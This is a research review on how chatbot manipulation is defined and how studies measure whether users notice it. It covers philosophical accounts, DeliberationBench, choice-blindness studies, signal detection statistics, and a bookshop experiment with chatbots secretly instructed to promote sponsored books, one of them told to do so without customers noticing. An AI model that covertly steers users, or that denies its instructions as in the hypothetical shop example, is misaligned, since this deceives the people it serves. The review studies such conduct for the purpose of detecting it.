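Noggle and Barnhill disagree about whose ideals matter. In Noggle's early version, the influencer must be trying to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty. Janice's father sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty, so he would not be manipulating her. Barnhill's definition refers to ideals that do not depend on the influencer's opinion, and adds that falling short of them is typically or probably not in the target's self-interest. If Janice's guilt is excessive and the trip would have been good for her, her father's sincerity does not rule out manipulation. The difference matters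 for chatbots, which may have no opinion about whether the beliefs they encourage are faulty.

Neither version handles plain pressure well. The parent who finally buys the phone may hold no false belief and feel nothing inappropriate. Noggle later revised his account to cover pressure by describing manipulation as an attempt to make someone commit a mistake. Klenk objects that an account based on intentions still leaves out influence that nobody intended. For example, a website owner might let software test hundreds of page designs and keep whichever sells most, and the winning design may trick people even though the owner never planned it.

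Klenk's own account in the 2021 paper is that manipulation is careless influence. One person manipulates another if he wants her to do, think or feel something and chooses his method without caring whether it reveals any reasons she may have for doing so. In the 2024 paper, Klenk calls this indifference and applies it to software by looking at a feature's function instead of anyone's state of mind. If a video site offers the next clip because this keeps people watching, and not to show them any reason to watch it, the feature is manipulative on this account, whether or not users realise what it is for.

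Klenk's definition covers guilt trips and software-selected designs, and it excludes the teacher, who picked her examples to make the reasons clear. It also keeps coercion separate, since a robber wants his victim to see the gun as a reason. But it covers much else. Klenk says that a job applicant who dresses up for an interview does not seem to be manipulating anybody. Yet she would probably wear the suit whether or not it told the employer anything about her abilities, which looks like the indifference Klenk describes. He can accept some results of this kind, because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and thinks that parents, for example, may often manipulate small children. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could fairly respond that such a definition no longer identifies a wrong, whereas defining manipulation as hidden influence at least identifies a specific one.

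The accounts also require different evidence. To apply Klenk's, an investigator would need to know how a company selected its chatbot's replies, for instance whether it trained the model to maximise sales, and interviews with users would add very little.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

Even people who agree that secrecy matters may mean different things by it. They may mean that the target did not notice the influence, that someone deliberately concealed it, or that it would have failed if the target had known about it. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, uses the last meaning. He thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events has its intended effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

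Suppose the bookshop has told its chatbot to favour one family saga and to deny this if anyone asks. Two customers receive the same five descriptions, but only one suspects that the shop is pushing the saga. If manipulation means unnoticed influence, the shop manipulated only the unsuspecting customer. If it means concealed influence, the shop treated both customers in the same objectionable way, because concealment depends on what the shop did, not on what they noticed.

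Applying Strudler's idea requires knowing what would have happened if the shop had been open about the instruction. The shop could find out by telling a random half of its customers about it. In an invented example, 20 per cent of customers buy the saga after talking to a neutral chatbot, 40 per cent after talking to the slanted one, and 39 per cent after talking to the slanted one and reading a notice about the instruction. Secrecy made almost no difference here, so on this test the reply was not manipulative for either customer, even though the shop tried to hide the instruction. If the figure with the notice were 22 per cent, nearly all of the effect would have depended on customers not knowing about the instruction.

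So the same reply manipulates one customer, both or neither, depending on which meaning of "manipulation" is used. The results change again if the model learned to favor the saga in training, without anyone instructing it to. Customers may be just as unlikely to notice, but no one is concealing anything.

The disclosure test has the advantage that an experiment can settle it, but the result depends on what the notice contains. A line about the shop's instruction would not alert customers that the other four descriptions are dull, so the slant might still influence them after that notice but not after a fuller one. Someone who learns that a manufacturer paid for a message may also dismiss an accurate fact in it, and that fact would then fail the test. The test can also miss manipulation that doesn't rely on secrecy, such as guilt trips and nagging. That is less of a problem for Strudler, who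 did not claim that his description covers every kind of manipulation.

### Whether the person would endorse the change

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) argues that secrecy is not essential to manipulation, since advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what they are looking at. He also wants a definition that does not depend on working out what an AI system believes or intends, so he proposes comparing where a statement leads people with where they would want to end up if they were well informed.

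The comparison uses what he calls *semi-ideal conditions*, in which a person has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to a question and has had enough time to think about it. He does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices.

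Suppose a man thinks it 40 per cent likely that a company protects his data properly, but would settle on 60 per cent with full information and time. A chatbot that lowers his estimate to 30 per cent has deceived him in Tarsney's sense, and one that raises it to 55 has not. A chatbot that raises it to 90 per cent has also deceived him, even though it moved him in the right direction, because he is now 30 points from his considered view instead of 20. Choices are harder to place on a scale than beliefs. For choices, Tarsney asks whether the statement leads a person to pick an option that, once informed, she would rank below the one she would have picked without it.

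Tarsney's standard for manipulation is the person's own considered view, not the truth or her objective good. Tarsney argues that a system designed to make people believe the right things might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that they reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. The system's builders would be deciding what everyone else should think.

Those who define manipulation as hidden influence will object that the test looks only at where people end up. The friends with the calorie articles pass it because the drinker agrees that she should stay sober. Tarsney remarks that he trusts navigation apps so blindly that he could easily be manipulated into driving past particular restaurants. If the detour cost him no time and he bought nothing, it is unclear whether his own definition would cover this. The bookshop may also pass. The shop's instruction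 is not public information, so the test depends on whether the customer, knowing all about the books, would think the saga a worse choice than the one she would otherwise have made. If the books are about equally good, she might not mind the result, though she could still mind how the shop brought it about.

In principle, researchers could run the test by measuring people's views before and after they talk to the chatbot, and again after a long period of research and reflection. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and notes that companies can modify models faster than anyone could test them. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to flag misleading statements and add context. A much easier approximation is to tell participants afterwards what the chatbot was trying to do and see whether they keep their choices, but this gives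 them only one of the relevant facts and very little time to reflect.

### Comparison with fair deliberation

Another approach is to take a process that most people already regard as a fair way to change minds and check whether chatbots move opinion in the same direction. Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench to do this, using as the standard deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the same survey again. People who disagree about tax policy might still agree that this is a reasonable way to form a view on it.

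Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each a topic and one of six models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They encouraged participants in the discussion group to use the model to explore their own views. They did not tell the model to persuade, and instructed it only not to reveal its name or maker. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The comparison group chatted about travel.

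Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the polls. This link was statistically significant for the questions on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01), where p is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. It held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. The travel group showed no significant link (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), which Hewitt and colleagues take as evidence that the discussions themselves were responsible. That is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large, so a similar link would have been harder to detect there.

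Participants' individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for the political questions and 1.30 points for the chatbot questions. These figures include movement in either direction and changes that would have happened anyway, so they do not isolate the net effect of the conversations. About 44 per cent of participants in the discussion group thought the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some of them much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others.

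In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points, but in the chats it barely changed (+0.03, p = 0.71). The overall spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the polls and grew by about 0.1 in the chats, although the growth was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy might explain the difference, since a chatbot may be more inclined to agree with someone than a stranger from the other party would be.

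The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their standard. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, so no poll is entirely neutral. The ideal of deliberation behind the standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration. And a chatbot might sometimes do better than a poll, for example by supplying an important fact that the deliberators never heard. It would then be wrong to mark the chatbot down for disagreeing with them.

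A deeper problem is that people trust deliberative polls because of how they work, while the benchmark compares only their results. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot might reach similar results in a very different way, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls. Suppose that deliberation made people more favourable to some energy policy, and that a company that stood to profit from the policy secretly told its chatbot to promote it. Hewitt and colleagues would be especially concerned if a chatbot departed from the polls in ways that benefit its maker, but this chatbot's results would match them.

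## How researchers measure whether people noticed

Researchers mostly have to ask people whether they noticed a chatbot steering them, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much to trust the answers.

### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe small studies in which they influenced people's answers and then asked them to explain those answers. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

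In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. The researchers expected students who had memorised "ocean–moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the relevant pair raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

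Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this third had noticed the influence. For each expected answer, they estimated how many students the cue had influenced by comparing students with and without it. They then divided the number who reported an influence by that estimate. The results ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some answers, the cue had an effect that no student reported, while for others, far more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected.

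People also reported influences that weren't there. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86 per cent of the students who had read the description thought it had added to the impact.

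Nisbett and Wilson propose that people do not observe what causes their judgements, but infer it from their theories about what sways people. In the novel study, students who had not read the description predicted almost the same effect as those who had read it reported. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people's reports about a chatbot will partly reflect what they already believe about chatbots. Someone who thinks all chatbots are biased may report bias after any conversation, while someone who thinks only lies and flattery persuade people may report none after a chatbot has steered them with well-chosen facts.

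These studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some of the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. And a cue may have been only a minor cause among several.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

People also have to remember their earlier opinion to know that a conversation has changed it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment in which Bem and McConnell tested this. Participants wrote an essay against their own view, and those who felt they had freely chosen to write it moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new view. A comparison group remembered accurately. The order of the questions may have contributed to the result, since people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant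 to give a different one a moment later.

A 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman was closer to a persuasive chat. High school students gave their views on busing, which meant sending children to schools further away for racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three like-minded students discussed the subject with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the group's view. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. They then remembered having been, on average, against it from the start, even though the researchers had warned that they would check the answers. No student reported that the discussion had changed his position.

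Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found a similar pattern with written arguments. They recruited 128 students with firm beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks after stating their belief, the students read a one-sided article, which opposed that belief for about half of them. The scale ran from 1, the most extreme position on the student's original side, to 9, the most extreme on the other. Students who read an opposing article moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, but remembered having started at 3.58. They had moved 1.79 points and remembered moving 0.44, about a quarter as far. In a second experiment with 117 students, the figures were 1.74 and 0.44.

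Some of this error would have occurred without a change of mind, because weeks had passed and people chosen for their extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again. Students who read an article on their own side give a rough idea of how much. In the first experiment, their memories were off by 0.42 points, compared with 1.35 for those who read an opposing article. Students who recognised more of the article's sentences were no better at recalling their earlier belief.

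Wolfe and Williams prefer asking people to recall their earlier beliefs over asking whether those beliefs have changed, because the second question relies on the same faulty memory. Researchers can check a recalled belief against the one originally recorded. But recall is only part of noticing the effect, since people can remember an old view correctly and still misjudge what changed it.

### Choice blindness

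People may fail to notice when someone replaces their stated opinion with the opposite one. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden call this *choice blindness*. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers ask people to choose between two options and then secretly give them the one they rejected. Many don't notice and go on to explain why they preferred it.

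Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people in a park to fill in a paper survey, then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the wording of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. Participants caught 47 per cent of the reversals, including a few that they mentioned only afterwards, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to catch its reversal, but participants still missed nearly a third of the reversals where their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

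In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers about taxes, healthcare and other issues during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, so that the answers seemed to favour the opposing political bloc. They asked each participant to justify about four of the altered answers, and participants corrected 22 per cent of these. Afterwards, participants' voting intentions had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line towards the bloc their altered answers favoured. In a group whose answers the researchers left alone, voting intentions moved an average of 1.7 millimetres towards the bloc their real answers favoured.

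Just over half of the participants with altered answers corrected at least one. But they assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the researchers. So people can notice that something is wrong without realising that someone is doing it deliberately. A chatbot user might similarly notice an odd recommendation and assume the chatbot made a mistake.

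Other choice-blindness experiments have given different results. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, but people were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't caught the alteration. This suggests that noticing comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no question can miss. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12 per cent of the alterations in one experiment and 41 per cent in another. The experiments differed in several ways, but one possible explanation is that only the first used a paper survey, and people are less likely to suspect that answers have changed on paper than on a computer.

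These percentages can't be applied directly to chatbots, because choice-blindness experiments test whether people notice a false record of their own answer, while a persuasive chatbot gives them new reasons or information.

### The case for trusting people's reports

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), think psychologists have been too quick to conclude that people don't know why they do things. One of their examples is the stocking study, in which shoppers usually looked at the identical pairs from left to right. If shoppers preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last, they would end up choosing the one on the far right. Quality would then really be their reason, and position would matter only because it set the order in which they looked. To show an unconscious influence, the study's researchers would have had to ask shoppers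 whether they compared the pairs in sequence, and find that they denied it.

Newell and Shanks also describe studies in which people showed more insight. In one, participants made predictions from several clues and rated, as they went along, how much they had relied on each. Their ratings closely matched the clues' actual influence on their predictions. In another, family doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts, one of which showed how much weight that doctor had given to factors such as cholesterol and age. The doctors each picked the three charts that seemed most familiar, and their picks included the right one about half the time, compared with a quarter by chance.

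Newell and Shanks conclude from evidence like this that unconscious influences on decisions have little convincing support. In *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) accept the call for better methods but consider such scepticism unwarranted.

Whether a user seems to have noticed a chatbot's influence depends a good deal on whether researchers ask for her reasons or for where those reasons came from. Newell and Shanks distinguish what a person is thinking when she decides from whatever led her to think it. A diner who orders spinach because it is healthy knows her reason, even if she has forgotten that her mother told her so. Newell and Shanks don't count the mother's remark as an unconscious influence. The bookshop customer may likewise correctly report that she chose a novel for its rich characters, without realising that she thinks they are rich only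 because the chatbot described them and didn't describe the characters in the other books. A chatbot could therefore steer people by supplying their reasons, even if Newell and Shanks are right that people generally know what their reasons are.

### What the common questions capture

Researchers can ask users about the chatbot's aim, the slant in its advice, or its effect on them, with more or less prompting. The table gives versions of the main questions for someone who has just talked to a chatbot about books or policies.

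| Question or task | What the answer captures |
|---|---|
| "How balanced was the chatbot?" | Awareness of a slant |
| "How much did it influence you?" | The person's belief about the effect |
| "What do you think this study was about?" | Unprompted suspicion of an aim |
| Funnel debriefing: open questions first, then increasingly specific ones | Suspicion, and how much prompting it took to bring it out |
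| "Which book or policy was it promoting?" | Knowledge of the particular aim |
| Flagging any reply that seems to be steering | Awareness of the attempt at a given moment |
| "What did you think before the conversation?" | Knowledge that one's own view has moved |

A low rating for balance is ambiguous unless researchers also ask which way the chatbot leaned. The bookshop customer might call it biased because it ignored her favourite author, without noticing which book it was promoting.

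Users' ratings of how much a chatbot influenced them are even harder to check, because nobody can observe what a particular person would otherwise have thought. Researchers also need to compare these ratings carefully with those from users of a neutral chatbot. Users of the neutral version who report being influenced may well be right, since neutral information can change minds too.

An open question about the study's purpose doesn't suggest an answer. But it is about the researchers' aim, which may differ from the chatbot's. Someone who has taken part in many experiments might guess that this one is about persuasion without having noticed any slant. Another participant might notice the slant, assume the model is just not very good, and write that the study is about how people shop for books.

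Funnel debriefing moves from open questions to specific ones to try to get the benefits of both. In a study by Nisbett and Schachter (1966), which Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants took a placebo pill before receiving electric shocks. Those who expected the pill to cause palpitations and trembling tolerated four times as much current as the others, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. An interviewer first asked why they had taken so much current, then whether they had thought about the pill, and then whether it had occurred to them that the pill was having physical effects. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed reported having blamed the pill. The interviewer then explained the theory, and participants typically agreed that other people might think that way, but not that they had done so themselves.

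The late questions in a funnel can also lead people to report suspicions they never had. In the moral survey, Hall and colleagues ended by showing participants how the trick worked and asking whether they had suspected anything like it. They acknowledge that this may have encouraged people to say yes, since saying no meant admitting they had argued against their own view. Reporting results for each stage, instead of one overall figure, shows how many people reported a suspicion only after prompting.

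Asking people to name the promoted item gives researchers an answer that they can mark, but some people will guess correctly. If a share *k* of customers know which of five books the chatbot favoured, and the rest guess at random, the share who name it correctly is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/5.

So if 36 per cent name the right book, only 20 per cent know which book the chatbot was promoting. Even 20 per cent may be an overestimate, because customers might name the book they bought, which would be right more often than chance because the chatbot had steered them towards it. The question also reveals that the chatbot was promoting something, so researchers should ask it after the questions about bias.

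Having users flag replies during the chat avoids relying on their memory and shows which message made them suspicious. But it also alerts them to look for steering. A person who knows she is supposed to catch a chatbot misbehaving will read its messages differently from someone who only wants a novel to read, so the results better reflect what people can detect when they try than what they normally notice.

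### Four standards for a good measure

Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that research on unconscious influence can be only as convincing as its measures of awareness. Newell and Shanks propose four standards for these measures.

*Reliability* means that factors unrelated to the behaviour under study don't affect the answers. An answer may be unreliable if a user denies that a chatbot influenced her because she doesn't want to seem gullible, or reports bias because she thinks the researchers hope to find it.

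*Relevance* means asking about information that affects the behaviour. Asking shoppers about the position of the stockings fails this test if they were comparing quality in sequence. Asking users whether a chatbot made false statements would also fail if it steered them by leaving facts out.

*Immediacy* means asking people whether they noticed anything while they are making the decision, if asking doesn't change it, or as soon as possible afterwards. A customer who was briefly suspicious may have forgotten it by the end of a long questionnaire.

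A measure is *sensitive* if it gives people good conditions for reporting what they know. For example, a user may be unable to describe a chatbot's slant from memory but point it out immediately when rereading the transcript.

These standards can conflict. Giving a customer the transcript helps her remember the chat, but she may notice that four of the five descriptions are dull only when she rereads them side by side. Her answer would then show that the slant can be detected on a second reading, but not that she detected it while choosing a book. Asking her during the chat avoids this problem but may make her more wary for the rest of it. Researchers can address both problems by randomly assigning some participants to answer during the chat and others afterwards, then checking whether the early questions changed participants' choices.

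### Detection rates and false alarms

In a hypothetical experiment, 30 per cent of the people who talk to a slanted chatbot report that it was biased, so most do not report noticing. But 20 per cent of the people who talk to a neutral version also report bias. The 30 per cent is the *detection rate*, the share of people exposed to steering who report noticing it. The 20 per cent is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of people not exposed to steering who report noticing it anyway.

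Researchers usually combine these rates using signal detection theory, which assumes that each user forms an impression of how biased the chatbot was. After neutral conversations, these impressions follow a bell-shaped normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After slanted conversations, they follow the same curve shifted upwards by an amount called d′ ("d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the better users can tell the slanted chatbot from the neutral one. Users report bias if their impression is stronger than some threshold *c*.

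The function z converts a proportion to its point on the normal curve. Half of the curve lies below its average, so z(0.5) = 0, and proportions smaller than half give negative values. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. The false-alarm rate is the share of the neutral curve above *c*. The curve is symmetrical, so the same share lies below −*c*, and z(false-alarm rate) = −*c*.
2. The slanted curve has its average at d′, so the threshold lies *c* − d′ above that average. By the same reasoning, z(detection rate) = d′ − *c*.
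3. Subtracting the first result from the second removes *c*, which leaves

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

In the example, z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, so d′ is about 0.32, which indicates a weak ability to tell the chatbots apart. If researchers picked one user of each chatbot at random, the user of the slanted one would have the stronger impression of bias about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if nobody could tell the difference.

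If 70 per cent of users did not report noticing, their ability to detect a shift could still be at almost any level. Every row of this table has a detection rate of 30 per cent, and only the false-alarm rate changes.

| False-alarm rate | d′ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.53 | Reports of bias separate the chatbots fairly well |
| 20% | 0.32 | They separate them slightly |
| 30% | 0 | They don't separate them at all |
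| 40% | −0.27 | People suspect the neutral chatbot more often |

A simpler model assumes that people either detect the slant for certain or have no idea, and that those with no idea report bias as often as users of the neutral chatbot do. Under this model, 12.5 per cent of users in the original example detected the slant. Of the other 87.5 per cent, one in five reported bias without detecting it, which adds 17.5 percentage points and brings the total to 30 per cent. So more than half of the apparent detections were lucky guesses.

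The reliability of a report of bias also depends on how common slanted conversations are. In the example, 60 per cent of reports are correct if half of all conversations are slanted, but only 14 per cent are correct if one in ten is slanted, because there are many more neutral conversations that can produce false alarms.

### How the question can prompt suspicion

In the word-pair study, almost no students mentioned the cues when explaining their answers, but when the researchers asked whether the cues had played a part, about a third said yes. A researcher could use the same students' answers to argue either that people are oblivious or that many of them notice.

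Signal detection theory offers one explanation for such differences. A suggestive question may lower the threshold at which people report bias without making them any better at detecting it. Suppose the researchers in the invented experiment ask "Did you notice the chatbot trying to manipulate you?" instead of "How was the chatbot?" The detection rate might double to 60 per cent, but if the false-alarm rate also rises, to 47 per cent, d′ is still about 0.32.

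The comparison group, which talks to a neutral chatbot, has to answer the same questions in the same order. This becomes awkward at the end of a funnel, when an interviewer tells users what the chatbot was doing, because telling the comparison group the same thing would be a lie. Researchers can instead tell everyone that some participants talked to a chatbot with a hidden aim, then ask each person whether they think theirs had one. That statement is true for both groups, although it still encourages suspicion.

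The formula can mislead because it assumes that impressions are equally spread out in both groups and that slanted replies don't change how readily people report bias. A chatbot that flatters its users might make them reluctant to criticise it, which would lower d′ even if they saw the slant. Researchers often calculate d′ from many judgements by one person. Wolfe and Williams, for instance, had each student decide whether each of 60 sentences had appeared in the article. In a chatbot experiment, each person may give only one answer, so d′ describes the sample as a whole and doesn't show who is good at detection.

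Small samples also make awareness hard to detect. With 100 people in each group, a gap between 30 and 20 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −2 to 22 percentage points, so the result would not be statistically significant. This doesn't mean that nobody noticed. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes how Vadillo and colleagues analysed 67 learning experiments in which tests had found no significant awareness of the pattern participants were learning. When they pooled the results, they found a small but clear awareness effect. The average test had only about a one in five chance of detecting awareness.

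### Selecting people who did not notice

One way to look for unconscious influence is to ask people whether they noticed the chatbot shifting their beliefs, then check whether beliefs shifted among only those who said no. Shanks argues that this method can produce evidence of unconscious influence even when there is none.

When people misreport whether they noticed a chatbot's slant, the results can look like unnoticed influence even if there was none. Suppose a chatbot steers 1,000 people in an experiment. Half of them pay attention, notice the slant and are persuaded anyway, and their beliefs shift by 10 points. The other half barely read the messages, notice nothing and don't change their beliefs. If one person in five answers the question about noticing incorrectly, through forgetfulness, embarrassment or a misreading, the 500 people who say they noticed nothing will include 100 who did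 notice. On average, this group's beliefs will have shifted by 2 points, although nobody was influenced without noticing.

Results become more misleading as the question used to measure awareness gets less accurate. Shanks imagines a test of awareness no better than a coin toss. It would label half the people "unaware" at random, and in this example their beliefs would have shifted by 5 points, as much as everyone else's.

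The underlying problem is *regression to the mean*. A measured score combines a person's true awareness with random error. These errors tend to cancel out across the whole sample, but not among the lowest scorers, many of whom scored so low partly because of bad luck. If they took the test again, their average would move towards that of the whole group.

*The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, a later paper that Shanks co-wrote, illustrates this with 50 simulated people. Their true awareness averages 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. Because the test is noisy, 18 of them score below 0.5. A researcher would classify those 18 as unaware, but 14 of them have true awareness above 0.5.

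The size of the error depends on the test's reliability, *r*, here in the statistical sense of the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

true average of the selected people = group average − *r* × (group average − their measured average).

In the simulation, the reliability, *r*, is 0.2. If the selected people score 0.35 on average, their true average is about 0.6 − 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.35) = 0.55, which is still better than guessing would produce. With a perfectly reliable test, *r* would be 1 and the measured average would need no correction.

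Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, argue that Shanks exaggerates the problem with post-hoc selection, which they consider minor when the awareness test is reliable and its scores are unrelated to people's performance. The reply accepts the point about reliability but not about performance, because a noisy test underestimates the selected people's awareness whether or not awareness and performance are related. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer, in *Functional dissociations vs. post-hoc selection*, also regard the method as a fallacy. A single question at the end of a chat is probably not a very reliable test, so the problem is a real concern for chatbot experiments.

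Analyzing only the people who later reported no bias also undoes the benefit of random assignment, since they may differ from the rest in how closely they read or how much they already agreed with the chatbot. Researchers may even have cause and effect reversed, because someone the chatbot has persuaded may judge it balanced now that they share its opinion.

Shanks and his co-authors recommend designing an experiment so that the whole group is unaware, instead of picking out unaware people afterwards. For a chatbot, this could mean making the slant so subtle that people report bias equally often with the slanted and neutral versions, in a sample large enough to rule out all but a tiny difference. If the slanted version still shifted beliefs, that would be much better evidence that it influenced people without their noticing the attempt.

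## Experiments with chatbots that had a hidden aim

Researchers who give a chatbot its hidden aim can check whether users' suspicions are right. Salvi and colleagues did this in their bookshop experiment. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books, and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The shop's software randomly chose a fifth of the books each customer saw to be "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and a customer unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20 per cent of the time.

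### Five versions of the bookshop

Customers in the *search* group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first on each results page. In the *chat placement* group, a chatbot recommended five books at a time and put the sponsored one first, but the shop showed every book with its standard description. The *persuasion* group used the same chatbot with an added instruction to steer customers strongly towards sponsored books without telling them. The *labels* group also had a persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned these customers that it would promote some books, and the shop marked those books "Sponsored". In the *concealed persuasion* group, the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books without customers noticing. The researchers randomly assigned each chat customer to one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

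After choosing a book, customers said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the shop had favoured.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Named books that really were sponsored | Detection accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
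| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the gap between 22.4 and 26.8 per cent could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

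Salvi and colleagues also found that customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Praise for the sponsored book showed no such link, probably because nearly every persuasive conversation contained it. These are correlations, since the models chose their tactics in response to each customer. But if the caveats and flat descriptions did influence choices, a customer watching for sales talk about the sponsored book would have missed them, because they were in the descriptions of the other books.

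### What the accuracy score measures

The last column of the table gives the figures that Salvi and colleagues emphasise. If a customer reported bias, her score is the share of the books she named that really were sponsored. If she reported no bias, her score is zero. The average for the persuasion group is roughly the share who reported bias (22.3 per cent) multiplied by their average accuracy (80.1 per cent).

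The low scores mostly reflect people who did not report any bias. In the persuasion group, those who did report bias usually named the right books, whereas guessing would have been right about a fifth of the time. Some may just have named the book they had chosen, which in this group was usually a sponsored one.

The score is harder to interpret for the labels group. The researchers had told these customers that the chatbot would promote certain books, and the shop had labelled those books, yet 60 per cent reported no bias. It seems unlikely that they all missed both the warning and the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot argued. Another possibility is that they didn't regard openly announced promotion as bias.

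On either explanation, someone can answer "no" to this question while knowing that the shop is promoting something. Some customers whose books had no labels may also have recognised the chatbot's enthusiasm as sales talk, but reported nothing because they thought it normal for a shop. The 22.3 per cent in the persuasion group may therefore understate how many people were aware of the attempt.

### How far to trust a report of bias

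With chat placement as the comparison, the false-alarm rate is 10.7 per cent, and d′ for the persuasive chatbot is

z(0.223) − z(0.107) = −0.76 + 1.24 = 0.48.

A randomly chosen customer from the persuasion group would have a stronger impression of bias than one from the placement group about 63 per cent of the time. For the concealed version, this falls to 55 per cent (an effect size of about 0.19), which is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

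These d′ values are probably too low because the comparison chatbot also favoured sponsored books, by putting them first, and some of the customers who reported bias in it were right. If only half of the reports of bias in that chatbot were false alarms, d′ would rise to about 0.85 for persuasion and 0.56 for concealed persuasion. The true false-alarm rate is unknown because the experiment had no version without promotion.

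A report of bias is also less informative when steering is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations were with the persuasive chatbot and 900 were with the one that only places sponsored books first. At the rates in the experiment, about 22 of the 100 customers and 96 of the 900 would report bias, so only about 19 per cent of the reports would be correct. With the concealed chatbot in place of the persuasive one, the figure would be 13 per cent, barely better than the 10 per cent expected from picking conversations at random. Halving the false alarms would raise the figure for the persuasive chatbot to about a third.

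A regulator could therefore conclude very little from one complaint about a biased chatbot. Many users' answers to the same question would be much more useful. With about 400 customers in each group, the gap between 22.3 and 10.7 per cent was far too large to be due to chance. User surveys could thus help to identify a chatbot that steers people, even if most individual reports were wrong about the conversation they described.

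### The price of concealment

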